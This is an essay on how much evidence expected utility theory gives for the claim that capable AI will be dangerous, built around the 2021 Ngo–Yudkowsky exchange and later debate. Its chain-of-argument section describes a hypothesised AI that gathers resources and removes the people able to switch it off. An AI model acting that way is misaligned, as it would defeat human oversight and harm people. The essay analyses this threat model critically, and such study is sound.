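# How much evidence a general theory of agency needs before it can support strong claims

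## The claim about agency and the demand for better evidence

A general theory of agency describes what all things that choose and act have in common, whether they are people, animals, companies or machines. The best known is expected utility theory, which economists, statisticians and philosophers use to describe choice under uncertainty. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use it to forecast the behaviour of machines much more capable than any that exist, and they conclude, often with great confidence, that such machines would by default be dangerous to everyone. Because nobody has observed such a machine, their confidence has to come from the theory and from what people already know about other kinds of agents, especially humans.

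Critics of this reasoning accept that people want things, make plans and often succeed, but they doubt that such familiar facts can support such a strong conclusion. They ask for harder tests, especially advance predictions, which are derived from the theory before anyone knows the result. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this demand of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a text conversation on 14 September 2021. The transcript contains the best arguments on each side.

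### Expected utility and consequentialism

Expected utility theory describes an agent that gives each possible outcome a value (its utility), weights that value by the probability of the outcome, and picks the option with the highest total. For an action *a* the total is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and u(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

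Suppose a traveller can reach a meeting by coach or by train. The coach is cheaper and arrives on time 70 per cent of the time, while the train arrives on time 95 per cent of the time. At the coach fare, she values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0. The more expensive train ticket lowers both values by 2, so arriving by train is worth 8 if she is on time and −2 if she is late. The expected value of the coach is 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 = 7.0 and that of the train is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−2) = 7.5, so she takes the train.

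Suppose that she takes the coach instead. The theory can explain that too. If lateness bothers her less, so that a late arrival is worth 4 by coach and 2 by train, the coach totals 8.2 and the train 7.7. An observer therefore learns very little from one choice about whether she maximises expected utility, since some plausible set of values fits either choice. The theory starts to rule out choices only when her values stay the same from one choice to the next. Under the first set of values, she should switch to the coach once its punctuality passes 75 per cent. If she still takes the train when the coach is on time nine days in ten, either the theory or the estimate of her values is wrong.

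That switching point is an example of fine-grained evidence, meaning observations on which rival theories of choice disagree. Her preferences for being punctual and for paying less are coarse evidence. They are real and easy to observe, but almost any theory of choice would predict them. Much of the argument about AI depends on how much coarse evidence can support.

The second term that needs care is consequentialism. In ethics it is the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but in this debate it means only that an agent chooses its actions by their predicted results. Yudkowsky sometimes says "navigating a path through time" instead. He applies the term broadly. Ngo objected that people often follow a concept such as honour, or an instinct against killing, without thinking about where it leads. Yudkowsky answered that these people still have a consequentialist structure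 but are not fully aware of it. He likewise sees expected utility at work wherever something weighs possible futures against each other in order to plan, whether or not anybody puts numbers on the weights.

Such a broad reading lets a great deal of behaviour count as an instance of the theory and makes it harder to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

### The strong claim as a chain

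The strong claim is that any sufficiently capable AI will, by default, approximate an expected utility maximiser over outcomes and therefore be dangerous. A reader commenting on the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion summarised the reasoning roughly as a chain in which capability implies coherence, coherence implies outcome-seeking, and outcome-seeking implies danger. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky endorsed this summary.

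Coherence here means having preferences that expected utility theory can represent. The usual reason for expecting it in a capable system is that incoherence is wasteful. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap, ends up with the drink she started with and three pennies poorer. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Yudkowsky suggested to Ngo that the way to grasp the concept of utility might be to do an exercise as homework, a few dozen times. The exercise is to take an agent, possibly a human, whose choices allegedly cannot fit expected utility, and work out how to extract money from it or what free money it would turn down. According to the argument, a system that solves hard problems cannot be wasting resources this way, at least not often.

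Coherence does not determine what an agent's preferences are about. An agent might consistently care about how it behaves, such as whether it keeps its word or stops when its operator tells it to. The next step in the argument assumes that a capable agent's preferences are mainly about the state of the world after it has acted, including long after.

The last link relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI with a goal for the future is more likely to achieve it if it has more computers and money and no one can switch it off. People own those resources and can switch it off, so an AI with goals even slightly different from theirs would have reason to get them out of the way.

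Each link needs at least one bridging assumption, a premise that applies a result about ideal agents to a real system. Doubts about the links also compound. Someone who gives each of the three links a 90 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 73 per cent. At 70 per cent a link, the conclusion gets about 34 per cent. High confidence in the conclusion requires very high confidence in every link, and it is fair to ask what observations could justify that confidence.

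### The exchange of 14 September 2021

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement (an AI's repeated improvement of its own design) and that the arguments from consequentialism might have the same fault. He thought the step from consequentialism to human extinction needs the extra premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people ought to state such premises explicitly, but he did not agree that the real world's messiness is, by itself, much evidence about which way a forecast will go wrong.

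After a break, Ngo asked how much the predictive successes of economics counted as evidence that expected utility theory is a powerful formalism, and whether the theory had predictive successes elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution shaped human brains for life on the savannah and people with those brains went to the Moon. The mechanism he had proposed earlier in the day was that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and a simple pattern can carry over to conditions very unlike the ones that produced it. He added that thinking of utility as something that belongs to economics is far too narrow.

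Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions. Yudkowsky conceded that there were few, because a deep theory mostly predicts things that people have already worked out from shallower generalisations. This is probably his most interesting point. Evolutionary psychology, for instance, predicts that human beings will enjoy sex. A listener dismisses this as common sense, but Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the human mind specifically predicts it. The listener forgets that organisms might instead have had a passion for rolling down hills. Similarly, he argued, human beings would not think as they do if hard optimisation for outcomes did not tend to produce minds that map out possible futures and act on them.

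Yudkowsky is right that a fact does not stop being evidence because everyone knows it. But creatures that want only to roll down hills make a poor rival hypothesis (another account of the same agents, which the evidence must distinguish from his), because nobody holds it. Someone who doubts his strong claim also expects people to want things, form plans and enjoy sex. These facts are strong evidence against the view that minds have no purposes at all, but much weaker evidence for his account of purposes over a more modest one.

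Ngo accepted that most predictions of a deep theory would not be new, but said that biologists have drawn a range of novel predictions from evolution and that a theory of comparable power should yield some too. Yudkowsky then predicted that an AI that is "otherwise a large blob of layers", if trained until it solves many novel problems, will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible futures. It will also tend to use the product of the two, "by default, usually, roughly", to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. This is fully an advance prediction, but it is almost the same as the claim in dispute, and in 2021 nobody could check it on the kind of system he meant.

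When Ngo asked again for predictions that had already succeeded, Yudkowsky gave him plain ones: people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer actions that lead to what they want a lot by routes they think likely. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for a way around it. Ngo found it strange that a theory with such strong implications about things nobody can yet verify offered so little about things people can verify. Yudkowsky thought Ngo had this backwards. He said that his worry rested on no exotic assumptions and that the theory made the same kind of claim about unobserved agents as about observed ones.

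Ngo said that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only when someone derives the predictions invalidly. Ngo replied that the point at issue was whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly.

Expected utility theory, as the formula above shows, contains nothing about neural networks, training or switches. Getting from the formula to a statement about a future AI requires extra premises, and someone who already believes the conclusion can add them without noticing. Checking the theory against known facts does not expose this error, because someone who knows the facts can adjust the derivation until it fits them. This is harder to do when the prediction is made before the result is known.

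Ngo wanted advance predictions mainly because people who see a theory match the available data beautifully tend to overestimate, sometimes dramatically, how much the data favour it. Science guards against this with falsifiable predictions, which Ngo called "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid the mistake. He argued the point with Yudkowsky's own example, evolutionary psychology. It obviously explains some things well, he said, but many people have also misapplied it, and without advance predictions it is very hard to tell the good applications from the bad. He later added that people cleverer than either of them had been badly wrong about how well a theory fitted data they already had. At one point, though, he called such a fit important evidence.

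Yudkowsky thought that people use the lack of a good enough advance prediction as an excuse when they want to reject evolutionary psychology or the dangers of AI. The theory holds that people want and expect things with various strengths, and combine the two in choosing. He asked what this theory, if true, could predict that no other theory possibly could. Ngo answered only in general terms. He said that deeper theories make more and stronger predictions and explain things in unexpected areas, and he was unsure whether expected utility theory was a deep one. He named no test, which is a weakness in his case as he put it that day, but he could have asked for something like the traveller's switching point.

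Yudkowsky next argued that the world offers only two major cases of general optimisation processes, natural selection and human beings. He said people can either reason as validly as possible about what different theories imply for those two cases, even though the outcomes are already known, or profess great modesty and then forecast anyway, using theories they have not stated. Ngo drew the opposite lesson. With only two cases, it seemed to him a major omission that nobody had used a theory of intelligent agency to make successful predictions about either.

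I think both points are logically sound, and they answer different questions. The scarcity of data is a good reason to use what is available, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a confident answer.

The two then argued about what kind of theory it is. Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability count as deep fundamental theories. Ngo said that they do and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. For probability, he cited most applications of the central limit theorem (the result that the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve). Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, including optimal stopping algorithms, which tell a searcher when to take the best offer so far. He thought such a claim was too easy to make, and irrelevant to whether these structures appear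 inside an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human being's. Ngo considered these successes better than nothing. Yudkowsky is right that the usefulness of a piece of mathematics does not show that a trained machine will embody it, and this limits his own argument too.

Yudkowsky claimed less confidence than Ngo's criticism seemed to imply. He said that if this had been a matter of thermodynamics, there would have been no debate, and he would have just told the inventor that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Without a formal theory that had made detailed, correct advance predictions, he says that things look a certain way and watches for a "miracle", his word for a favourable surprise. Political forecasters with good records make well-calibrated predictions on murkier questions, often without a clearly stated theory. It is reasonable to make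 a judgment without a well-tested theory, but it would be a mistake to be as confident as if one had such a theory.

Ngo said that he had never recommended helplessness. He said he had pointed to a large warning sign, and that Yudkowsky was driving past it while denying that signs of that type exist. It is hard to tell how far Yudkowsky had lowered his confidence. Earlier in the day he had put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10 per cent, but he attributed much of that low figure to people being unprepared to use one, so it is not his probability that the theory is wrong.

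Near the end, Yudkowsky made one more complaint. Ngo had asked him to respond to an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano on how fast AI would advance, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had also asked what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. By his account, much of the essay explained why those theories need not fit even the known record of hominid evolution. The complaint is serious because requiring advance predictions only from the pessimist would unfairly favor the other side.

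### What the two sides dispute

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the moderator, suspected that they had found a "meta-crux", a disagreement about method that their disagreement about AI might depend on. It concerned, in his words, "what sorts of conclusions one is licensed to draw from what sorts of observations", and it might explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated on a few outcomes while Ngo's were spread out.

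Yudkowsky and Ngo agree that people plan and that known facts can support a theory. Both reject what they called humble ignorance, though Ngo does so somewhat less firmly. They disagree about what human planning lets us conclude about agents that nobody has observed, built by a different process and perhaps far more capable. Yudkowsky thinks human planning reveals a simple structure that a capable mind will have by default, while Ngo considers it compatible with several accounts, some of which imply much less about AI.

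Eleven days later, Ngo wrote one such account. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages split so recently that a major change in the underlying algorithms seems unlikely. He therefore attributed the gap in achievement mainly to a range of small adaptations and to culture, which chimpanzees had no way to accumulate. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so on this account later systems should not make a similar leap by gaining access to it. His broader view was that pattern-memorisation and general intelligence are ends of one spectrum. He admitted that it was post hoc and that this counted against it, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT language models appeared.

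In a comment on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky said he sounds confident only when he believes he has a more detailed picture of the underlying mechanisms than the other person is using. He also said there were obvious reasons not to win debates by correctly listing what present systems lack, since the list would tell people how to build AGI. Withholding such a list may be prudent, but outsiders then cannot examine that part of the case or count it as evidence.

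### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects future AI to work more like a brain than like a language model, shares their alarm. He argues that such systems will be ruthless unless someone invents new techniques. But in *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) rejects the argument from agency, which holds that a superintelligence will behave like a utility maximiser. He says the argument begs the question because it assumes what it is meant to show, that a superintelligence's preferences will be purely about future states of the world. He expects a superintelligence to have some such preferences but thinks it could also have others. After a commenter said that he had misread Yudkowsky, Byrnes added a note acknowledging that he might have.

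Another challenge came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in his 20,000-word essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). A passage that a commenter reproduced beneath Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), contrasts a "simple theoretical model" with observation. Amodei writes that the model has a hidden assumption that AIs pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist manner. Anthropic's researchers, he writes, have found that AIs are far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations picked up from human text.

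Yudkowsky answered, in a passage quoted in the same discussion, that the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers describe a machine that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain. A superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would produce the same result. Another objection was that Amodei had mistaken a carefully argued conclusion for an assumption. Mowshowitz called Amodei's description a straw man and pointed to the book-length statement of the real position. He wrote that power is useful for almost any goal, and that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also see reason to acquire it. He accepts that current AIs are psychologically complex but expects the complexity to disappear as their limitations do. If he is right, Anthropic's findings about present models are only weak evidence against the strong claim, but he then needs separate evidence that the complexity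 will disappear.

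## When a successful prediction supports a theory, and how much

Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence for expected utility theory, and Ngo asked for successful predictions. We can compare the two using the likelihood ratio, the usual measure of how strongly an observation supports a theory. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the ratio is 1, the observation gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, however impressive it is.

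### The Moon landing as evidence

Consider an invented example with three hypotheses about capable agents:

- H1: they approximate expected utility maximisers.
- H2: they plan, but their preferences are incomplete or depend on the context.
- H3: they do not plan.

An observer gives these hypotheses starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She then learns that people reached the Moon, which she thinks had a probability of 0.9 under H1, 0.9 under H2 and 0.01 under H3. Following Bayes' rule, she multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.003, and divides each product by their sum, 0.633. Her new probabilities are about 0.43, 0.57 and 0.005.

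H3 has collapsed, as it should. H1 has risen from 0.3 to 0.43, so its supporters could truthfully say that the Moon landing made their theory more probable. But H2 has risen in the same proportion, because the likelihood ratio between H1 and H2 is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds between them are still three to four. H1 gained probability only from H3, which hardly anyone in the dispute holds.

Now suppose she runs a choice test, in which she describes the same two options to people in two different ways and checks whether their preference reverses. A maximiser that cares about results should usually choose the same option whatever the wording, so she puts the probability of a reversal at 0.1 under H1 and at 0.6 under each of the other hypotheses.

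| | H1: maximisers | H2: looser planners | H3: no planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probability of reaching the Moon | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| After the Moon landing | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| Probability of a reversal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After the landing and a reversal | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Probability of no reversal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After the landing and no reversal | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.003 |

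A reversal favours H2 over H1 by six to one, and no reversal favours H1 by a little over two to one. A cheap experiment can therefore help distinguish two hypotheses when a famous twentieth-century engineering project gave no evidence for either over the other.

Yudkowsky would presumably reject one of these inputs. On his view, a mind that wastes its resources through incoherence would not get very far, so he might give looser planners a 0.3 probability of reaching the Moon. The landing would then raise the probability of H1 to about 0.69 and lower that of H2 to about 0.31. This is a good argument, but it depends entirely on the 0.3. Defending that figure requires showing that agents with context-dependent preferences usually fail at large projects, which the landing alone cannot do.

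### Prediction and accommodation

The calculation is the same whether the result came before or after somebody thought of H1. But a person has to estimate the probabilities, and someone who already knows the result can overestimate how likely H1 made it. For example, someone who already knew that people reverse their preferences might have decided that H1 made a reversal fairly likely all along.

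Philosophers call a theory's fit with data "accommodation" if the theory was designed to fit them, and "prediction" if the data played no part in its design. Older definitions depended instead on whether the data were known before the theory was proposed. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) explains why the data's role in the design is the better test. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, but he seemingly didn't use it to construct general relativity, so the theory gets whatever credit a prediction deserves.

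The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that the hypothesis is stronger because of that ground.

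Data can support a theory that was built to fit them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates the class average from her pupils' test scores. The scores support her claim as strongly as they could, because a false average would not have fitted them. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant training experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some high correlations would probably appear by chance even if no connection existed, so an investigator who picks those out afterwards has learnt little.

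Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment to show what a prediction can add. A recorder watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. A forecaster writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two now have the same theory and the same evidence, yet most people would trust only the forecaster about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing all 99 tosses by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, so a reliable method becomes the more likely explanation even if it seemed very improbable at first.

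Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. The recorder's claim about the hundredth toss is then about as credible as the forecaster's, because anybody can see the pattern. In Maher's version, the forecaster's success matters because it is evidence of a pattern that the onlookers cannot see.

Yudkowsky is in a position like the forecaster's before the tosses. He says he sees a simple structure behind human planning that others miss. An onlooker who doesn't see it can either learn to, which Yudkowsky thinks would take a lot of practice, or wait to see whether his predictions come true. Ngo later explained his request in roughly this way. He wrote that he didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, and was asking what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions.

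According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White (2003) compares a theorist whose theory fits a fact to an archer who hits a target. The fit suggests that whatever led her to the theory had a good chance of leading her to the truth, but only if she didn't choose the theory because it fit that fact. White thinks successful predictions keep some of this advantage even for judges who know everything she knew, because people can't fully see how reliable their own methods of weighing evidence are.

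Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more mechanical explanation. Measurements contain errors, so a good theory will not match them perfectly. A theorist who pushes for a closer match fits the errors along with the pattern (overfitting), and her theory does worse on new data. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

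One guard is the Akaike score, which subtracts a penalty for each adjustable number in a model:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is how many adjustable numbers the model has. Suppose that a model with two of them reaches a log-probability of −20, and a model with eight reaches −17. The scores are −22 and −25. The simpler model fits the existing data less well, but one should expect it to predict better. Counting adjustable numbers is not always a good guide, though. Machine-learning models can sometimes fit noisy data exactly and still do well on new cases. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is a puzzle only for someone who expects simpler models to generalise better.

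Hitchcock and Sober apply the idea to two invented scientists who end up with the same data. Penny proposed her theory after seeing part of the data and predicted the rest accurately, while Annie saw all of it before proposing hers. If a judge can compute both scores, Penny's success adds nothing. If the judge doesn't know what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them, her success is a reason to trust her theory more. Hitchcock and Sober leave open how often real science resembles each case.

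Yudkowsky's theory looks much more like the case in which the judge lacks the scores. Nobody has listed or counted its adjustable parts, and he keeps some of his reasons private. Advance predictions therefore matter more for his theory than for a published model that anyone could inspect.

Scientists' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether a prediction supports a theory more than an accommodation does. In *State of the field*, Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus discuss a scientist who falsely presents a result she already has as one she predicted. People regard this as serious dishonesty, which makes sense if predictions carry more weight. But the historian Stephen Brush has argued that in several episodes, including the bending of starlight by the Sun, scientists gave no extra credit for a result that came after the theory.

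Dellsén adds that accommodated data are somewhat more trustworthy in one way, because nobody can have faked them to suit a theory that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky's everyday facts are as safe from such faking as data can be, but Ngo never doubted them, so this advantage does little to support the disputed inference.

### The adjustable part

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, the philosopher John Worrall judges evidence for a theory by how much of the theory had to be set using the data, and denies that it matters in itself which came first. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. An experimenter can calculate that wavelength by passing the light through two slits and measuring the light and dark bands that result. The theory with that wavelength added fits the bands, but only because she used them to choose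 the number, so they support the completed theory only if there is independent reason to believe that light is a wave. If the completed theory then gives the right answer for a different experiment, with one slit, that result supports both the completed theory and the wave theory itself.

When a theory has nothing to adjust, nobody can tune it to fit the facts, so it makes little difference when those facts became known. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that the planets occasionally move backward across the sky. This motion follows if the Earth is a planet that periodically passes the others. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles and adjust them to obtain the same motion. The observation therefore supported the Copernican theory much more, even though it was known before either theory.

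Probability theory can measure how much an adjustable part weakens the support a theory gets from fitting an observation. Suppose a theory has ten equally likely settings, and only one fits the observation. Averaged over the settings, the theory gives the observation a probability of 0.1. A rival with no settings that entails the same observation has a likelihood ratio of ten to one in its favour. A defender can pick the setting that fits afterwards and claim a perfect fit, but that version began with only a tenth of the theory's probability. The calculation is the same for old facts as for new ones, but people who fit a theory to what they already know tend to skip it. An advance prediction prevents this because they have to choose the setting first.

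In expected utility theory, the adjustable part is what the utility function ranges over. Suppose a dinner guest takes a large slice of cake when there are plenty of both sizes, but a small slice when only one large slice is left. If the outcomes are slices of cake, no utility function fits both choices. If the outcomes also include whether the other guests think her greedy, one does. With enough detail in the outcomes, some utility function fits any behaviour.

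The adjustment may well be correct, since guests do worry about looking greedy. It can also be tested by having her choose again with nobody watching. But it would be a mistake to make the adjustment and then count both choices as further successes for the theory.

The strong claim requires an AI's utility function to depend on the state of the world after the AI has acted, not on its own conduct. Yudkowsky, however, read the theory more broadly to include honour and the instinct against killing. Human behaviour fits this broad reading extremely well, but most of that fit is no evidence for the narrow reading, which needs its own argument. Yudkowsky does argue for it, on the grounds that solving hard problems means steering the world towards results, and people should judge that argument separately.

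The same adjustment would make the choice test uninformative. Under H1, a reversal had a probability of only 0.1 because the outcomes did not include the wording of the options. If a defender includes the wording, that probability might rise to 0.6, the same as under H2. The ratio would then be 1 whichever way the test came out, so a reversal would no longer count against H1, but consistent choices would no longer support it either.

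### Selten's measure of predictive success

Economists have the same difficulty when they ask whether households spend money as if they were maximising utility. Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, proposed a simple correction in 1991. Take the share of the observed data that passes the theory's test and subtract the share of all possible data that would have passed it:

predictive success = pass rate − share of possible data that passes.

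The result lies between −1 and 1. A theory that rules out almost everything and is still always right scores close to 1, and a theory that allows everything scores 0 even though it is never wrong.

Such a test can be very easy to pass. Suppose a household has £12 to spend each week on bread and coffee. In the first week bread costs £1 a unit and coffee £2, and in the second week the prices are swapped. The household buys 2 units of bread and 5 of coffee in the first week, then 5 of bread and 2 of coffee in the second. Each week it could have bought the other week's shopping for £9 and had £3 left over, so no stable utility function under which more is better can explain its choices. A household fails this test only if it spends more than two-thirds of its money on the more expensive good in both weeks. One that divided its money at random each week would fail one time in nine.

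So about 89 per cent of random spending passes. If 95 per cent of real households passed, predictive success would be only about 0.06. If prices had stayed the same while the household grew richer, no pattern of spending could have failed, so even a perfect pass rate would have scored 0.

Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford used Selten's measure in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011). They tested whether the purchases of each household in a large Spanish survey could have come from one stable utility function. Nearly all the households passed, but nearly all the possible ways of spending the same budgets would have passed too, so the theory's predictive success was close to zero. The test concerned utility without risk, but the same caution applies to expected utility.

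Passing also does not separate maximisers from some plausible rivals. A household that spends half its money on each good out of habit passes every time, even if it has never weighed one purchase against another. The measure compares the theory only with random spending, which is an easy rival to beat, so it does not show how the theory does against a better one.

Selten's measure also clarifies Yudkowsky's point about creatures that roll down hills. A theory on which people want food and sex and plan how to get them scores very well if all imaginable creatures count as possible data, because it excludes nearly all of them. But the relevant comparison for the strong claim includes only the creatures that Yudkowsky's critics consider possible, and the theory excludes almost none of those.

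### Valid mathematics and evocative metaphors

In a comment under the published transcript, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo had been asking for the wrong kind of support. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, so bold predictions, such as the existence of Neptune, are a proper test of it. Probability theory is valid mathematics, and it makes little sense to ask what it has discovered. Yudkowsky imagined someone demanding proof that calculus was powerful enough for the job, instead of asking Newton how he knew that his calculations matched the planets. He put expected utility in the same category as calculus, and thought the sensible question was how anyone knows that a real system ends up close to the abstraction.

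This is a good distinction, and it answers part of Ngo's original question, since no experiment could refute the formula for expected utility. But the claim that a trained machine will resemble the formula is about the world, like Newton's claim about the planets. The bridging assumptions therefore need as much evidence as the theory seemed to need before.

Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense outside the special cases it was defined for. The link between calculus and mechanics is so clear that it leaves little room for confusion. Expected utility is well defined in what he called "very limited artificial domains", but beyond them it might be an evocative metaphor. He compared it to using fluid dynamics as a theory of the economy, since money flows and markets can be turbulent. He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, because he thought there was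 something very important about consequentialism. But he could not distinguish Yudkowsky's predictions from those that the financier George Soros might draw from his theory of reflexivity, or a complexity theorist from self-organisation. A full explanation of the abstraction would have been the best remedy. Ngo asked for advance predictions as a substitute, much as one tests whether people really expect what they say by asking them to bet.

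Ngo's best-developed comparison is between utilities and health points, the number in a video game that shows how much more damage a character can take. He agreed that if doctors had a coherent version of this number for real patients, it could help them decide whom to treat first. But he thought it would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the number contains no information about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways. He thought utilities were a similarly bad guide to designing an AGI, and that a good account of goals would have to deal with concepts, instincts and desires, and what each does in the mind as a whole.

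The health-points analogy is a stronger objection to some uses of the theory than to others. A forecaster who wants to know whether a very capable AI would win a conflict with people may need only a crude overall number, as in triage. But the strong claim also depends on what the AI wants and why. Knowing that an agent has a utility function doesn't tell us what the function is about, just as knowing a patient's health points wouldn't tell a doctor which organ was failing.

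Another commenter thought the abstraction could be repaired by excluding utility functions that do not look like goals at all, such as one that rewards only a single exact sequence of events. If theorists used what is known about cognition to decide which functions to exclude, the rest might capture what matters about pursuing a goal. Ngo doubted it, because the researchers who built symbolic AI had tried to map the mind's concepts onto mathematics and had failed badly, though he called this parallel loose. The proposal is at least the right kind of repair, because every function that theorists rule out in advance makes the theory less able to fit whatever happens.

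### The burden of proof

A commenter who writes as dxu thought that Ngo was looking for a shortcut. Some theories, dxu argued, are so well grounded that general worries about bias and missing predictions are weak objections to them. Before learning why energy is conserved, a person can imagine a universe just like this one except that energy is not conserved. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws follow from symmetries in the laws of physics, and a person who understands her proof can no longer coherently imagine such a universe. To challenge such a theory, a critic has to identify a particular part of it, find an important difference between that part and the new case, and show that the difference undermines the conclusion. Ngo had not said how he thought expected utility theory would fail, so dxu gave little weight to his question about its track record.

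Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Other people have proposed deep theories that connect AGI with capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics, and a reader who had to accept each theory until she found its flaw would accept them all. He added that he couldn't say how such theories were wrong, because most attempts to unify many fields are too vague to be wrong, and the hardest part is reaching a theory specific enough to be wrong.

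Another commenter suggested that counterexamples quickly expose bad theories. For instance, an AI that killed everyone would not look like the next stage of capitalism. Ngo replied that a believer could call it one more step in capitalism's growing destructiveness. The commenter answered that people know a real counterexample when they see one, but he conceded that a crackpot would reason the same way. Karl Popper had made the same complaint as Ngo about Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis, which he thought their followers could stretch to explain anything.

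A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses, and "your theory might be wrong" doesn't give any observation a definite probability. A critic who wants evidence to count against H1 therefore has to offer something like H2, and dxu was right to ask for it. But the theory's defender has to go first, by giving a definite probability under H1. If he can't say which results H1 makes unlikely, nobody can calculate the ratio, and the critic has no obligation to guess.

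Even dxu's example supports this. Noether's proof applies to the real world only if the laws of physics have the required symmetry, and dxu accepted that a critic could attack that premise. Physicists can be confident in the premise because they have tested it thoroughly. The premises that link expected utility to trained machines have no comparable record of testing.

Abandoning a theory at its first failed prediction would still be too strict. If a heat engine seems to exceed the theoretical limit on efficiency, a physicist looks for a hidden source of energy before she gives up thermodynamics. One participant, who had offered an advance prediction about bacteria, suggested a fair rule. A theory's defenders may blame a failed prediction on an assumption that is not central to the theory, but they should then be able to find the violated assumption. If they look and find nothing, he said,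 that is a very big strike against the theory.

### Whether the demand is selective

Yudkowsky had charged that people demand advance predictions selectively, and he doubted that Ngo had asked Paul Christiano for any.

Ngo's record is mixed but mostly good. He applied the standard to cultural evolution as well as to reflexivity and self-organisation, even though his own explanation of why humans outpaced chimpanzees relies heavily on culture. He wrote that calling cultural change a type of evolution is closer to a metaphor than to a truth that should hold in very novel circumstances. He also noticed that he had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, and he wrote his September document partly to put forward positive beliefs and specific claims that others could attack.

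The charge is stronger in a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo argued that AI's impact should have few sudden thresholds, because at every stage people will do whatever the machines cannot. This was a general argument about a situation nobody had seen, and he cited no successful predictions to support it. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that none in particular came to mind, and that his model did not imply he should know such things, except in rare flashes.

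In the same conversation, though, Yudkowsky applied the standard against his own view. Asked about the abilities of the language model GPT-3, he called them some evidence for Dario Amodei's viewpoint because Amodei seemed to have "made something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo then recalled that Christiano had been optimistic about language when Ngo visited the AI company OpenAI in the summer of 2018. He immediately qualified this, saying he did not know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had progressed by then. Both men evidently thought it matters who predicted a result in advance.

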